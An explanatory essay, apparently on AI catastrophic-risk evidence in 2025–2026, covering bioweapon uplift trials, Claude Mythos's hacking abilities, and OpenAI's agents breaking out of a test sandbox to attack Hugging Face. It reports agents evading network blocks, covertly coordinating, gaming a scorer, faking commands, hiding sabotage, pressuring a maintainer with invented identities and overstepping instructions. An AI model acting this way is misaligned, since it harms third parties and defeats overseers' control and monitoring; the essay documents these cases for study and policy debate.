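A deeper objection is that lack of knowledge may not be what stops people from carrying out biological attacks. RAND counted only 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of those 36 killed nobody. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the skill evidently don't want to use it this way. The article quotes Amodei's reply that AI would give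 the skill to people who already have the motive. The historical record can't settle this, because it shows only that the skill and the motive rarely occur in the same person.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs many of the biology tests, answered the search-engine argument by telling Transformer that getting all the information in one reply is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The trials of 2025 were better suited to testing this claim about uplift.

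### The Claude Opus 4 trial and the stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. Accounts of the decision to use them often cite the finding that people using the model did 2.53 times better at planning to acquire a bioweapon.

In the trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% of the available marks and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. The ratio was 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for the older Sonnet 3.7, regraded by the same standard.

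The 2.53-fold difference was in marks for written work, with partial credit, not in the likelihood of making a weapon. Every participant made at least one critical error, so both groups would have scored zero if Deloitte had counted only workable plans.

The result was also below Anthropic's threshold for concern. The company had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. But with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper threshold. Chance could easily have pushed the result above the lower one. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

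Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Biodefense experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. It scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic regarded as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another. On a set of questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17 of 33, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

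Anthropic therefore did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. It called the new protections "precautionary and provisional" because it could no longer clearly rule the danger out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes that statement and examines whether the tests justified the decision. Epoch AI also found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests, so those tests could no longer separate a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. It made an exception for a harder virology test from SecureBio.

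In effect, Anthropic bore the burden of proof, as Russell and MIRI had wanted. But they had wanted development to stop if a company failed to meet that burden, whereas Anthropic added filters and released the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. It again did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In December it still described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, according to Transformer. Both companies had activated their safeguards before anyone had published a large trial of whether models help beginners in a laboratory.

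### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

That trial was already under way. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited around Boston 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR. From June to August 2025, the volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, attempting harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use a language model.

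The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. So the experts overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much the models would help them.

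Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the success rate, the level at which Anthropic saw significant additional risk in its 2025 threat analysis. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but does little to rule out a moderate one.

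The details suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. If that were right, about 87 of 1,000 people attempting the sequence with AI would succeed, compared with 66 without it.

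The trial can also be compared with Karnofsky's tripwire, a 10% chance of success for a novice with a model's help. Four of the 77 people succeeded, about 5%, but this doesn't rule out a true rate of 10%, because at that rate a group of that size would have four or fewer successes about one time in nine. However, the volunteers did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so their success rate probably overstates what a beginner could do alone.

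### Why the results differ

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. The novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

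| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two chatbots from summer 2023 | Written attack plan | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4 | Written acquisition plan | 2.53 times the average mark |
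| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several from 2025 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several from mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; not significant |

Better models probably explain part of the change since 2024. Anthropic's trial supports this, because Opus 4 produced a larger gain than the older Sonnet 3.7 under the same marking scheme. But better models can't explain the difference between the last two rows, since both groups of novices used much the same models, including Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

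The laboratory made the bigger difference. Both groups of volunteers there rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone work teaches things that text does not. Models also gave wrong answers on the hardest tasks, and beginners couldn't always tell. Volunteers with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks they lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

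The scoring also matters, because Anthropic gave marks for each part of a plan, which rewards partial progress, whereas Hong and colleagues counted only people who completed all three core tasks. Both trials found that AI helps with partial progress, and neither found a benefit for complete success. The headline ratios are also compatible, because Anthropic's 2.53 falls just inside the laboratory trial's confidence interval.

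Expertise may increase or reduce how much a model helps someone. A trained biologist can spot the model's mistakes and ask better questions, but has less to learn from it. The trials haven't separated these effects, because the biologists and students in the 2024 comparison used different versions of GPT-4.

Some critics thought the evidence as a whole was too weak to support firm conclusions. A few weeks before the laboratory results appeared, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked some necessary comparison groups and used methods too different to combine. They considered missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they wanted trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold gain. The laboratory trial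 meets that standard for a fivefold gain but not for a doubling, and there is no agreement on the smallest effect that matters.

### The models of 2026

The companies had released newer models by the time the laboratory results appeared, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of danger. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can significantly help a better-equipped team make a new one that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

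In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described another trial of written work, with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write instructions for making a virus, and graders looked for 18 possible errors that would each make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors, and the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic reported that the Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody produced complete instructions, and the group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that the company would have considered notable.

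These groups are small enough that chance could greatly affect their results. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours.

More than a dozen experts also tested Mythos Preview. The typical expert judged that it saved meaningful time, but none gave it the top rating, reserved for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One suspected that this was partly an illusion, because people have trouble noticing errors outside their own field. That explanation fits what happened to the novices in the laboratory.

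Anthropic again judged that the later Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic explained that the scarcity of expert talent limits the development of new weapons, and that the model could not yet replace that talent.

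Concern has therefore shifted from beginners toward people who already have some skill. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 worried more about a disgruntled virologist using AI than about an untrained person. In the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things*, mattsbiodefense (2026) described a different kind of skilled user, an AI engineer with no biology background who used a coding agent to adapt a specialized biology model in a weekend. This is a single case with no comparison group, but none of the novice trials would have covered it.

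### What the results mean for each position

The laboratory trial is awkward for anyone who wanted to use bioweapons as a starting point for regulation. Karnofsky had chosen them as a clear example that people could test. The largest and most realistic test then found no significant benefit from using AI, and critics of the biology case can fairly add that experts had predicted a benefit. Supporters can reply that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, that it tested models from 2025, and that even a small gain matters if many people try. These points are true, but they are less persuasive than the simple story of a chatbot that turns an amateur into a bioterrorist.

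The eight-week laboratory trial also bears on the older argument about loss of control. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI gets an unwitting person to do its laboratory work. In the trial, willing participants used mid-2025 models in a stocked laboratory, and most still could not complete the tasks. This is weak evidence against a scenario about a far more capable system, which could also hire a professional. On computer-based work, human involvement may even lower performance. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them, and virus instructions written by Mythos Preview alone had about as many critical errors as those written by biologists with its help.

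If the benefit is larger than the laboratory trial suggests, the problem is instead that the thresholds have already been triggered and development has continued. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the release of Opus 4 the "first real test" of the company's promise to withhold certain models until it had adequate protections. Anthropic kept the promise as written, since the policy allowed a release once the protections were in place. But the test was easy because the filters were ready by the release in May 2025. Anthropic had also lowered the level 3 security standard that month before meeting it.

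In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that sent a wide range of biology questions to an older model, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The filters inconvenienced researchers with harmless questions.

Among the founding thinkers, Karnofsky came closest to treating this as evidence that thresholds work, because he credited Anthropic's policy with getting its weapons protections built. That is a more modest claim than he made in 2024, when his tripwire was meant to delay a release if necessary.

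The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed only Anthropic as having run a trial with human participants, entering "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the other three. It evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study from 2024. The indicator credits a company for measuring the danger, whether or not the measurement restrained the company.

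In 2025, two leading companies decided they could no longer rule out that their models could give serious help with biological weapons, but neither stopped developing stronger models. This counts against evaluations by the standard Soares had set in 2023, that they should help persuade people to stop, but it looks like a qualified success by Christiano's standard, which was whether a company noticed the danger and had protections ready.

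The CB-2 threshold could be a harder test, because a model that can help experts design new weapons would be dangerous even if only a few people got past its filters. However, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model cover only automated AI research, so a model that reached CB-2 would not trigger them.

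## Cyber capability and loss of control, 2026

The biology trials left room for argument because a person still had to do the laboratory work. A model connected to the internet can hack without that kind of help, by finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it and running the code itself. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model off the market because it was so good at this. In July OpenAI disclosed that models taking a hacking test had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI was running the test to find out how dangerous its models' hacking skills were and what safeguards they needed.

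### Why hacking tests are hard to contain

Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is useful to a criminal, and would be just as useful to a model working against its operators. Laboratory skill would also be useful to both, but developers contain their models with software, not biology. They usually use a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's code can reach. A model that gets better at breaking into other programs probably also gets better at breaking out of its sandbox, so the sandbox becomes less reliable as the model's test scores rise.

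To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, testers switch off the refusals and filters that ordinary users face. MIRI's researchers recommended giving evaluators such versions in 2024. But this makes the test more dangerous, because some of those protections also restrain a model that nobody is directing. After the July break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the systems around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

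Misbehavior can also make a model harder to evaluate. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, tried to cheat so often that METR, which grew out of Barnes's team, could not confidently assess its abilities.

Even the victim of an attack may be unable to tell misuse from loss of control. Hugging Face went to the police believing that people had used AI to hack it, according to *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026), radio station KSJD's account of an NPR interview with Soares.

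### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks of searching real software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The developers hadn't known about these flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

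DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which cuts the failure rate roughly in half. The model's discoveries of previously unknown flaws in real software are more convincing than the score because, as Google's researchers cautioned in 2024, a benchmark of known flaws leaves out the work of finding where to look.

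Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It called the effort Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

In April, outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic published details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. It described three of these, so outsiders could check them. For many others it released a cryptographic fingerprint, which would let it prove later what it had known. Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for building the most capable model, and it planned to charge its partners once the free credits ran out.

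Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and it has since sold such models to the public with filters. In October it opened three tiers of access, with weaker filters, to security professionals who qualify.

In April, Anthropic presented the danger as misuse. It feared that these cyber capabilities would spread to people who would not use them safely, and it pointed to attacks that hostile states and criminals were already carrying out.

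### The case for reading Mythos as a control problem

Three weeks later, two policy analysts writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that officials were looking at the model in the wrong way. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) said officials should ask what a highly capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some freedom to act, and limits that its operators enforce imperfectly.

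Their evidence came mostly from Anthropic's own safety report. An early version of the model escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about the exploit on public websites. Fortune notes that researchers had told it to try to escape, so the escape showed only skill, but they had not asked it to publicize the exploit. In another case, a user asked the model to end one job and it shut down others as well. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

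Verma and Tkeshelashvili also cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview did not begin to sabotage research on its own. But when testers started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models and usually tried to hide what it was doing.

Anthropic had called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili disliked the comparison because climbers choose their risk, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane. But a better-aligned model can pose more risk whether or not the comparison is apt. If a new model oversteps its instructions half as often per task, but people give it four times as much work with access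 to real systems, the number of incidents doubles.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili's case is weaker because nearly all the severe incidents involved early internal versions of Anthropic's model, and the company said the final version behaved much better. They advised officials to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. In July, OpenAI's models had a very difficult goal, freedom to act and an insecure sandbox, the same combination the pair had described in April.

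### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company published its full account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training a research model it never meant to release. Copies of the model were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software, and then use it to reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know what it meant. They repaired the service and restarted the hacking tests, and by July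 8 the copies were in contact again.

Within days, OpenAI's agents had used several previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the company disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

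Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the incident, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that its scale surprised her. She had expected a handful of agents, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its systems, although reports differ on whether these took two and a half days or four and a half days.

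In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the test answers. The later investigation found that they could already work out the answers but expected an automated scorer to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

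Very hard tasks seem to have been an important cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents judged the attack unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

### The skeptics' case

Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since a company that sells cybersecurity tools might benefit from a story about how powerful its models are. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that OpenAI would hardly have invented an incident that forced it to pause training, which hurt its products and profits. Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its involvement, which is better evidence that the incident was real.

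A more serious objection is that OpenAI had asked the models to hack. The company had prompted them to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", as SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out, and had lowered their safeguards. That explains why they were hacking and partly why they were so persistent, but not why they targeted Hugging Face. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but went on to consider how the attack would serve its goal.

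Better procedures might also have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had systems that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behavior after studying the incident.

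One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, suggesting that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete a task and hid information because it helped. This is probably right about most of them, although some gave up their own tasks to help the group. If so, the incident is an example of the intermediate kind of misalignment, in which a model breaks rules to reach a goal, rather than the lasting hostile aims that the founding thinkers mainly feared. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also found "important nuance" in the story but thought people were right to be concerned.

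According to Astral Codex Ten, the small amount of damage reassured some readers, including the economist Tyler Cowen. The blog replied that the light rain at the edge of a hurricane is a poor guide to conditions at the center.

OpenAI's description of the break-in changed over the summer. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and stressed the models' capabilities, though it also mentioned a need for better alignment. Five weeks later, it called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote of possible "loss-of-control incidents".

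### Similar incidents at other testers

OpenAI was not alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares the break-in with two other disclosures that summer:

| Tester | Internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not allowed; agents found a way around the block | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, through an outside partner | Left on by mistake; Claude's instructions said there was none | Claude gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems |
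| UK AI Security Institute | Allowed | Agents took 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent |

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved only six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of turning up at least one case. The rate would surely be higher if every run had an open connection, but an ordinary test could easily miss behavior this rare.

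In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if carried out on the real internet, then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. Believing that it is in a test can therefore make a model more dangerous, as well as better behaved.

In the most serious British case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The UK AI Security Institute described this as the first time risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

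The Institute for Security and Technology classed all three disclosures as loss of control, at level 2 on a scale that runs up to 5. It found that the agents were focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to, and had no broader goal.

### How founding thinkers read the events

Soares treated the July hacking test as evidence of a control problem. In the interview that KSJD carried, he said that nobody had told OpenAI's models to cheat and that the models "didn't care". He warned of "a bad ending" if companies kept making AI smarter without knowing how to make it care. Asked whether humans were still in charge, he said yes, but perhaps not for long. In 2023 he had called evaluations "at least harmless", but this one ended in a break-in. He still saw some good in the incident, because the more people learn about how models get around instructions, the better their chance of correcting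 the behavior.

He also thought it lucky that the models did not seem able to cover their tracks. The investigation soon cast doubt on this. Cotra reported that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These were mostly small, obvious attempts to fool the automated scorer, but the same trick would mislead a person reading the transcript.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had already linked Mythos to wider concerns about advanced AI in a Fox News segment in the spring, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The institute was campaigning for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI and did not change that demand after July. In the autumn, MIRI named "a series of rogue AI incidents" among the events that had started a global conversation about AI. On MIRI's behalf, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed another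 post saying that policymakers have only recently become aware of the danger of extinction.

None of this suggests that MIRI had changed how it ranked the dangers. In Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, Yudkowsky usually responds to such events by saying that he has imagined this future so many times that none of it can affect him.

MIRI has become more willing to talk about smaller dangers. In June it announced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, hoping to attract readers who do not yet worry about extinction. This looks a little like the approach Soares criticized in 2025, though he objected to people hiding what worried them most, and MIRI states its main concern openly.

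METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, examined the agents' behavior and published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to the events of July 7 to 13. METR said that this was not a full investigation of the causes and called for independent investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

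That call gained force in September, when it emerged that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose an earlier incident. The newsletter *AI #185* judged that this changed the timeline in important ways.

The July events vindicated part of Barnes's early thinking. In 2023 she warned that using a dangerous model inside a company could be almost as risky as selling it, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal use only.

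Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra went further than the report. She wrote that the break-in felt more than halfway from the cheating that companies had documented six months earlier to a "full-blown AI takeover". She feared that agents would soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this could escalate into a takeover as the company handed them more of its work. Commenters questioned how agents could seize power within six months. One replied that her forecast for that period covered only the hidden operation.

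### The call to pace AI development

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the letter, which does not mention weapons, they warned that automated AI research might push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that progress. The letter had 1,224 signatures, including Amodei's, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

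Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks", suspecting that readers would think of models that sometimes escape and hack other companies, while some signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures would hold back an AI that could improve itself. In 2025 he had worried that talk of bioweapons hid the danger of superintelligence, and he now thought that talk of the July break-in could hide it too.

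In June, before the break-in, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules for the most powerful models, much like the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Anthropic had previously campaigned mainly for transparency, because Amodei thought rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers.

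His view of which risks would come first had changed less than his policy. He still expected biological risks to arrive before serious risks from autonomous AI, as he had told the Senate in 2023. Within about six weeks, agents acting without orders broke into a company. The break-in was probably too small to be the kind of autonomy risk he had in mind, but early signs of loss of control were arriving alongside cyber capability rather than after biological risks. By November he also wanted legal speed limits on AI's role in improving itself.

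### OpenAI's pauses

After the summer's disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release, strengthened its security during the pause, and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month.

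OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. In November, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

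Christiano and Karnofsky had wanted test results to trigger a pause before anything went wrong, but OpenAI stopped because of a break-in during a test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Ngo had predicted in 2024 that near-disasters would drive action better than evaluations would.

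### What officials now ask for

Members of Congress responded to the break-in with proposals on control as well as cybersecurity. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026). Two members introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, which is closer to MIRI's position than to any misuse rule.

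*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists the questions from Congress and the proposed ban as signs that people are starting to pay attention. 80,000 Hours has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It wrote that once-theoretical arguments were "being borne out by reality".

The White House moved more cautiously, sending OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft of a nominally voluntary framework for testing new models. Altman visited Congress at about that time to preview a model. When reporters asked whether the Hugging Face incident had come up, he said "Not really," according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China began talks on AI in September and that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October.

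The clearest federal statement on loss of control is the October guidance on "control incidents" from NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST's earlier misuse guidance did not cover such incidents. Federal agencies now advise on both loss of control and misuse, and some of the bills before Congress address both, but the agencies' guidance is voluntary.

In 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the renamed American institute to focus on "demonstrable risks". Loss of control was hard to demonstrate then, but a year later officials could point to a case in which AI agents had broken into a company's systems without human direction.

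## Stated risk rankings before and after the turn

Governments wrote their first rules mainly around weapons and cyberattacks, and paid little attention to loss of control until 2026. The founding thinkers' risk rankings changed less. Christiano is the clearest case of a changed belief, since he came to think loss of control was nearer than he had thought. Most of the others changed their tactics, jobs or audiences rather than their beliefs.

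### Christiano's estimates, 2023 to 2026

Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano about how advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and which techniques might make it safer. Two years later, Christiano published separate guesses at the probability of several bad outcomes within roughly ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces some of these guesses.

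| Outcome | Christiano's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over (15% through systems that people build, 7% through later systems that AI builds) | 22% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano gave no separate figure for misuse. The 9% includes AI-assisted terrorism along with wars between states, and the last 15% might include a dictator's use of AI. Together they come to 24%, slightly more than takeover, but much of that clearly isn't misuse, since he also had unwise commitments in mind. He therefore probably thought takeover more likely than misuse, though the figures don't show by how much.

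The gap is smaller for deaths alone. Christiano put the chance that most people die at 20%, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from everything else. This two-point difference is not meaningful, because he told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote, "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He thought AI might be able to do all AI research within several months to several years. After that, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language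 models, was invented. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

Christiano's other reason was that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for results. He wrote that it had long seemed possible in theory that such agents would seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested the problem was more than theoretical. His statement does not mention misuse.

He has given several more figures since, and they are easy to confuse because they cover different things:

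| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, given realistic efforts to avoid it |
| 2023 | About 50% | AI takeover if nobody makes any effort to avoid it |
| September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic loss of control within one year |
| September 2026 | 15% | The same within three years |
| November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover if developers build as fast and as easily as they can |
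| November 2026 | Maybe 20% | Misalignment ends normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage |
| November 2026 | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover within one year |

The coin flip and the 20% come from the Hinton Lectures, a series of talks in Toronto. Christiano gave the coin flip as the odds on the most reckless path, and Mowshowitz (2026) read it that way in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, however, Wilkins (2026) presented it as perhaps the best odds available over the next year or so. Christiano had given about the same figure in 2023 for a world that makes no effort.

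The 10% figure comes from a podcast a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. His estimate may not have risen from the 4% he gave in September. Because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, he could have described the risk as more like 10% than 1% even then.

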